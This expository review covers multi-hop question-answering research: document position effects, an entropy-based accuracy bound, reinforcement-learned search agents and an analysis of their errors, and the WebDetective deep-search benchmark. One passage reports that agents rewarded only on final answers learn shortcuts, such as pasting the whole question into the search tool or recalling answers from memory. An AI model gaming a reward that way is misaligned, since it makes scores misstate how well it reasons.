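Models that read their facts in supplied documents can also fail by not noticing a passage they need. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) separates this from failing to combine the passages. The study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions, each with 18 documents, two of them gold. The researchers divided the 18 documents into a beginning, middle and end of six each, and moved the gold documents among these sections.

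The distance between the two gold documents hardly mattered as long as both were in the same third. Moving them to another third changed exact match by 8.3 points on average, and by up to 14.8. The table shows the results when the researchers split the pair between a good position and a poor one.

| Position of the gold documents | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 29.7 | 35.7 |
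| Both in the middle | 18.7 | 28.2 |
| One at the beginning, one in the middle | 21.5 | 30.1 |

The split scores are closer to the lower score than to the higher one. The researchers call this the weakest link effect, since a chain fails if the model overlooks any part of it. Their claim that performance "collapses" to the weaker position is too strong, because Ministral's split score is above the lower of its other two scores and less than three points below their average.

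To find out whether the models had overlooked evidence or failed to combine it, the researchers added a sentence identifying the two documents that contained the answer. With both gold documents at the end, exact match on MuSiQue rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points, so the models could combine some pairs of facts they hadn't found on their own. But the sentence also let the models ignore 16 irrelevant documents, which makes combining facts easier, so the gain is an upper bound on the effect of overlooking evidence.

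Removing the distractors raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 23.3 to 40.5. With only the right documents to read, it still failed about 60 per cent of the questions. Some of these failures come from the strictness of exact match, which lowers these models' scores by roughly 8 to 15 points, but failures to understand or combine the passages must account for much of the rest.

Qwen3-8B did as well with all 18 documents as with the two gold ones when it could reason at length before answering. This thinking mode produced about six times as much text on the study's other dataset. Like the written steps in *Omanic*, it let the model go back and look again. The study didn't test any model above 32 billion parameters. The false chains that misled GPT-4 in 2024 no longer mislead current models much, so position probably matters less to them too.

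### A proposed limit on a single pass

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that some questions are too much for any model that must finish in one uninterrupted response, even with written steps. Their argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let Q be the question, D the supplied text, A the right answer and Y everything the model writes. Two quantities matter:

β = H(A | Q, D), the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the text

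C = H(Y), the most information that the model's output can contain

The output can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the information it contains, so at least β − C bits remain after the model has written Y. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain if the model is usually right. For N possible answers and accuracy Acc, the two facts together give

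h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log(N − 1) ≥ β − C

Here h(Acc) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability Acc, which is never more than one bit. If all N answers are equally likely, β equals log N, and the bound simplifies to

Acc ≤ min(1, (C + 1) / β)

If capacity is 200 bits, accuracy could still be perfect on a question that demands 201 bits or fewer, but could reach at most about 50 per cent on one that demands 400 bits. The researchers call this an accuracy cliff, though in the formula the maximum accuracy falls gradually beyond a threshold.

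The mathematics is sound, but it constrains real models only if β is large. In a well-made multi-hop question, the supplied text determines the answer, so strictly no uncertainty remains once Q and D are given. β is then 0, and the bound allows perfect accuracy. Even if a text left 1,000 names equally likely, β would be only about ten bits, and any model that can output each of those names has that much capacity.

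To get larger values, Wan and colleagues assume a formula for β with h hops and a text of length L:

β(h, L) = β₀ + α × L × γ^(h−1)

The first term is the same for every question. The second grows in proportion to the length of the text and is multiplied by γ for every additional hop. The formula now describes how hard a task is for a model, rather than the entropy in the theorem. The researchers then fitted β₀, α, γ and C to the measured scores separately for each prompting method. A curve with four adjustable numbers would probably fit reasonably well even if the theory were wrong.

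The measurements are useful even without the theory. Qwen3-14B answered questions about invented people and companies, using texts with distractors that closely resembled the evidence. The table gives its F1 scores for texts of 500 and 10,000 tokens.

| Hops | Answer only, 500 | Answer only, 10,000 | Written steps, 500 | Written steps, 10,000 | Several calls, 500 | Several calls, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
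| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

When it wrote out its steps, the model could answer four-hop questions about a short text and one-hop questions about a long text, but almost never four-hop questions about a long text. NovelHopQA didn't show this combined effect of length and hops, probably because a solver there can search for one anchor word, whereas here it can't recognise the next piece of evidence until it has the result of the previous hop.

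The last two columns show the researchers' own method, which uses several calls to the model. One call answers a single-hop question, and the program writes the result into the original question, discards the reasoning and calls the model again. The method helped most on long texts with several hops. The remaining errors often came from the rewriting, which sometimes dropped a detail such as a date and led the model to the wrong entity.

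### How search agents learn from these datasets

Search agents also work in several calls, and many now train on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA by reinforcement learning. The agent writes a search query for the question, and a program runs it and returns a few passages. The agent reads them and either searches again or answers. A script then compares the answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each question several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned more than expected. Nobody has to label the steps, because training needs only questions with short answers that a program can check, and these datasets have many of them.

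Search-R1, a 2025 method, gives a single reward for the whole attempt, which can't distinguish a good search from a bad one. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) tried to give each step its own credit. They trained an added component, called a critic, to estimate the probability that the agent will reach the right answer from its current state. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate.

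Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3 (the numbers are invented). A good search raises it to 0.6, so the search gets a credit of +0.3. The agent then summarises the passages but leaves out a date, which lowers the estimate to 0.4, so the summary gets −0.2. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0 and the answer step gets −0.4. The credits add up to −0.3, the difference between the reward and the starting estimate. Search-R1 would have penalised every step, including the good search.

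Kumar and colleagues trained their agents on about 170,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and a set of arithmetic problems, and kept MuSiQue for testing. The agents searched a copy of Wikipedia by word overlap and saw three passages per search. The table shows exact match for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 500 questions from each dataset.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
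|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, always searching | 30.8 | 26.6 | 11.4 |
| Search-R1 | 42.8 | 41.7 | 22.1 |
| Credit for each step | 47.9 | 48.3 | 30.4 |

Both methods improved scores on MuSiQue, which the agents had never trained on, so some of what they learned carried over to longer chains. Some of the gain came from making better use of what the model already knew. On questions that the model could answer without searching in at least one of five attempts, the agent with step-by-step credit searched 39 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for Search-R1, and was also more accurate (87.0 against 77.2). The untrained model could answer 43 per cent of 2WikiMultihopQA questions this way, but only 7 per cent of MuSiQue's.

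Skipping a needless search is sensible in a product, but it matters when the score is used to measure how well a model combines facts. An agent receives a reward of 1 for a right answer whether it followed every hop, remembered the answer or took a shortcut, and HotpotQA contains many shortcuts to learn from. Kabra and colleagues' agents, for example, learned to paste the whole question into the search tool.

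### One hundred errors on MuSiQue

Two annotators read 100 of the 348 MuSiQue questions that the best agent got wrong and assigned each to one category. They agreed on 87 and settled the rest by discussion.

| What went wrong | 2 hops (45 errors) | 3 hops (35) | 4 hops (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable query returned irrelevant passages | 21 | 17 | 10 | 48 |
| The agent wrote a poor query | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
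| The agent's summary dropped a needed fact | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| The agent combined the facts wrongly | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| The agent had the right material and gave the wrong answer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nearly half of the errors came from the search engine. In one case, the agent correctly split a question about the capital of the country where someone was born, but the search returned a passage about a different person with a similar name. This mistake is easy to make when searching all of Wikipedia, but the small collections used in many other papers largely prevent it.

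In 19 of the 100 cases, the agent had the facts it needed but combined them wrongly or gave the wrong final answer. For example, when asked which language people speak in the country where a river rises, the agent found the country and its languages but chose the language of the colonial period instead of the current official one.

The count of 19 failures of connected reasoning may be too low. Poor queries rose from 4 per cent of the two-hop errors to 30 per cent of the four-hop errors, though the sample had only 20 four-hop errors. A later query has to use the result of an earlier search, so an agent that fails to carry a name into its next query has failed to combine steps, even though the annotators classified the error under search. Counting all 14 poor queries would raise the total to 33.

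Kumar and colleagues tested how much the search engine mattered by giving the same trained agent a commercial search service, and its exact match on MuSiQue rose from 30.4 to 45.0. If each irrelevant result had been the only obstacle to a right answer, fixing them all would have raised the score to about 64. The new service surely didn't fix them all, but some attempts must also have failed after the search succeeded. A table that assigns each error to one category doesn't show those later failures.

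Faults in MuSiQue itself are almost absent from the table. Only three of the 100 errors are in the category "other", although the defective questions that Tao and colleagues found, and the questions with a second valid answer that Zhang, Niu and colleagues found, should be more common among errors than in the benchmark as a whole. The annotators may have counted some correct answers as the agent's mistakes.

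### How much of the route the question supplies

In all of these tests, the wording of the question indicated which facts to look for. *Demystifying deep search* distinguishes questions by how much help of this kind they contain, using the Australian footballer Kane Cornes as its example. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" lists the steps for the solver to follow. A question can instead describe the target, in this case a former footballer turned radio presenter who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007, and the solver looks for someone who fits. "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" gives neither the steps nor a description. The answer to all three is Graham Cornes.

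The last question would normally take one hop, because an article on Kane Cornes is likely to name his father. It takes several in WebDetective, a set of 200 questions with an altered copy of Wikipedia. The researchers removed the direct link between the starting page and the answer, found the shortest remaining path, and hid each name along that path until the agent had visited the page before it. An agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham. Like Trivedi and colleagues with MuSiQue, the researchers used a model to filter the questions. They kept a question only if the model failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed when any one piece was missing.

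The researchers tested 25 models with a search tool. They also recorded whether each model had enough information to answer, either from the pages it had visited or from facts it could recall when asked directly. The table gives both results as percentages for six models.

| Model | Had enough to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 50.5 |
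| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 72.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 24.0 |

Qwen3-235B collected enough evidence nearly as often as GPT-5 but answered fewer than half as many questions, a difference that a score for search alone would not show. The researchers also sorted the failures of models that had enough information to answer. GPT-5 failed 33 per cent of such questions even though it could have answered them from the relevant material alone. These failures resemble the overlooked evidence in the weakest-link study. GPT-5 failed another 18 per cent because it didn't use a fact that it could recall when asked about it separately.

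The last row shows that a model can still take a shortcut when the path is hidden. GPT-OSS-120B got every question wrong when it had enough information to answer, so all its correct answers, 24 per cent of the total, came on questions where the record of its steps was incomplete. On those questions it most likely remembered the direct fact, which the researchers had removed from the pages. They had filtered out questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but other models remember different facts.

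*Demystifying deep search* concludes that current systems are good at following a given path but poor at discovering one. Its main results cover only the questions without hints, so they don't show how much scores would rise if the same questions spelled out the path. The altered Wikipedia also adds difficulty, since few people would look for a man's father through his brother's stepmother. The tested models date from 2025, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

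Still, the distinction is a useful way to examine the older datasets, where the wording does part of the work.

| Question | What the wording supplies | What the solver must find |
|---|---|---|
| Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? (MuSiQue) | Both relations, in order | Nujoma, then Pohamba |
| Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? (HotpotQA) | Both bands and the property to compare | Two numbers |
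| Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? (HotpotQA) | Two properties of the answer | The player who has both |
| Who is the father of Kane Cornes? (WebDetective) | A person and a relation | The path and everything on it |

Every MuSiQue question includes the path to its answer, because workers wrote each one from a list of sub-questions. HotpotQA's chain questions also include the path, and its questions about an entity with several properties describe the target. A version of the Namibia question without hints might ask who was president in 2010, with every direct statement of the answer removed. The solver would have to find the path itself, starting from Nujoma and working forward through his successors.

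Working out the steps from a question's wording took some skill in 2021, when MuSiQue's step-by-step model did better if it received the correct sub-questions. It is probably easy for current models, given how well they followed the right chain in Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions. In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, such models still have to find each fact and use it in the next step. That is compositional reasoning as this field defines it, but it doesn't include working out which facts are needed when the question doesn't list them.
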